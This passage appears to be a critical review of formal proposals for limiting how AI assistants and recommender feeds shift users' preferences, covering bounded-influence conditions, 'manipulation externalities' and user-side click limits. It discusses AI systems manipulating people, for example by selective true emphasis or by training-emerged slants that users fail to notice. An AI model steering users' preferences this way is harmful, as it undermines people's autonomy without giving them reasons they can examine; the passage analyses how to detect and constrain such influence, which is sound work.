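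Bounded influence is meant to prevent this, but the proposed formulation has two fixable problems. The first is that it measures the distance between her expected preferences with the system and under the baseline. Suppose the baseline would leave her career weight at 0.5, and the assistant is equally likely to move it to 0.2 or to 0.8. The expected weight is still 0.5, so the measured influence is zero, although her weight is certain to move by 0.3. The 2024 model avoids this by comparing whole probability distributions. The second problem is in a limit that Kanwal and Tran add to control the speed of change. As written, it caps her distance from the baseline at any moment, so it treats a shift of 0.1 in one evening the same as a shift of 0.1 over a year.

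The separate condition on beliefs is an improvement, since it counts against a system that wins people over with falsehoods. It would not catch an assistant that says only true things but says more of them about her career. Keeping options open is sensible when a system knows little about someone, but many things people value, such as marriage or moving to another city, involve giving options up. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises a related concern, that an AI delegate could carry out a person's stated objective while reducing her ability to revise it. This avoids the difficulty with keeping options open, because someone can commit herself to a marriage and remain able to rethink what she wants from it.

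Kanwal and Tran say that they leave others to choose the baseline, the distance measures and the permitted amounts of change, and that their conditions are not the only possible ones. They correctly object that Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD criterion would often recommend doing nothing, but their own framework avoids this only once somebody decides how much influence is too much. They have not tested the framework on people or in simulation.

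A deeper problem is that most of the conditions concern how much a person changes and where she ends up. A good argument and three months of quiet emphasis could increase the weight she gives her career by the same amount and leave her equally satisfied, without misleading her. Both would then get the same result under the conditions, although only the argument gave her a reason she could examine. To distinguish them, a formal account would have to represent how the change came about.

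*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) defines a "manipulation externality" as a shift in one agent's preferences that another agent strategically induces, so ordinary changes of mind don't count. The definition covers a recruitment agency that pays for slanted replies, but it's less clear whether it covers a slant that emerged in training without anyone planning it. The paper also defines a "welfare selector", a rule that fixes which of a person's preferences count in each context. This lets economists specify precisely which preferences they are judging by, but it doesn't tell them how to choose those preferences.

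Users could also limit the influence themselves. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. A user who always clicks ends up at

ηx₀ + (1 − η)u₀

where x₀ is her initial opinion, u₀ is a position towards which the feed pulls her, and η is the share of her initial opinion that survives. If she starts at 0, the feed pulls towards 0.8 and η is 0.7, she ends at 0.24. If she clicks less and less, she returns to 0, and if she cuts back only as she approaches a limit she has set, she stays within it. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) adds that this protection costs her some content she would have enjoyed, so it is worth having only if she cares enough about not drifting.

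This approach leaves the judgement to the user, but it makes her initial opinion the standard and assumes she knows how far she has moved from it. In the 2023 writing-assistant experiment, few people noticed that the assistant was slanted. A user who failed to notice a feed's influence could underestimate how much her opinion had changed and let the feed change it more than she intended.
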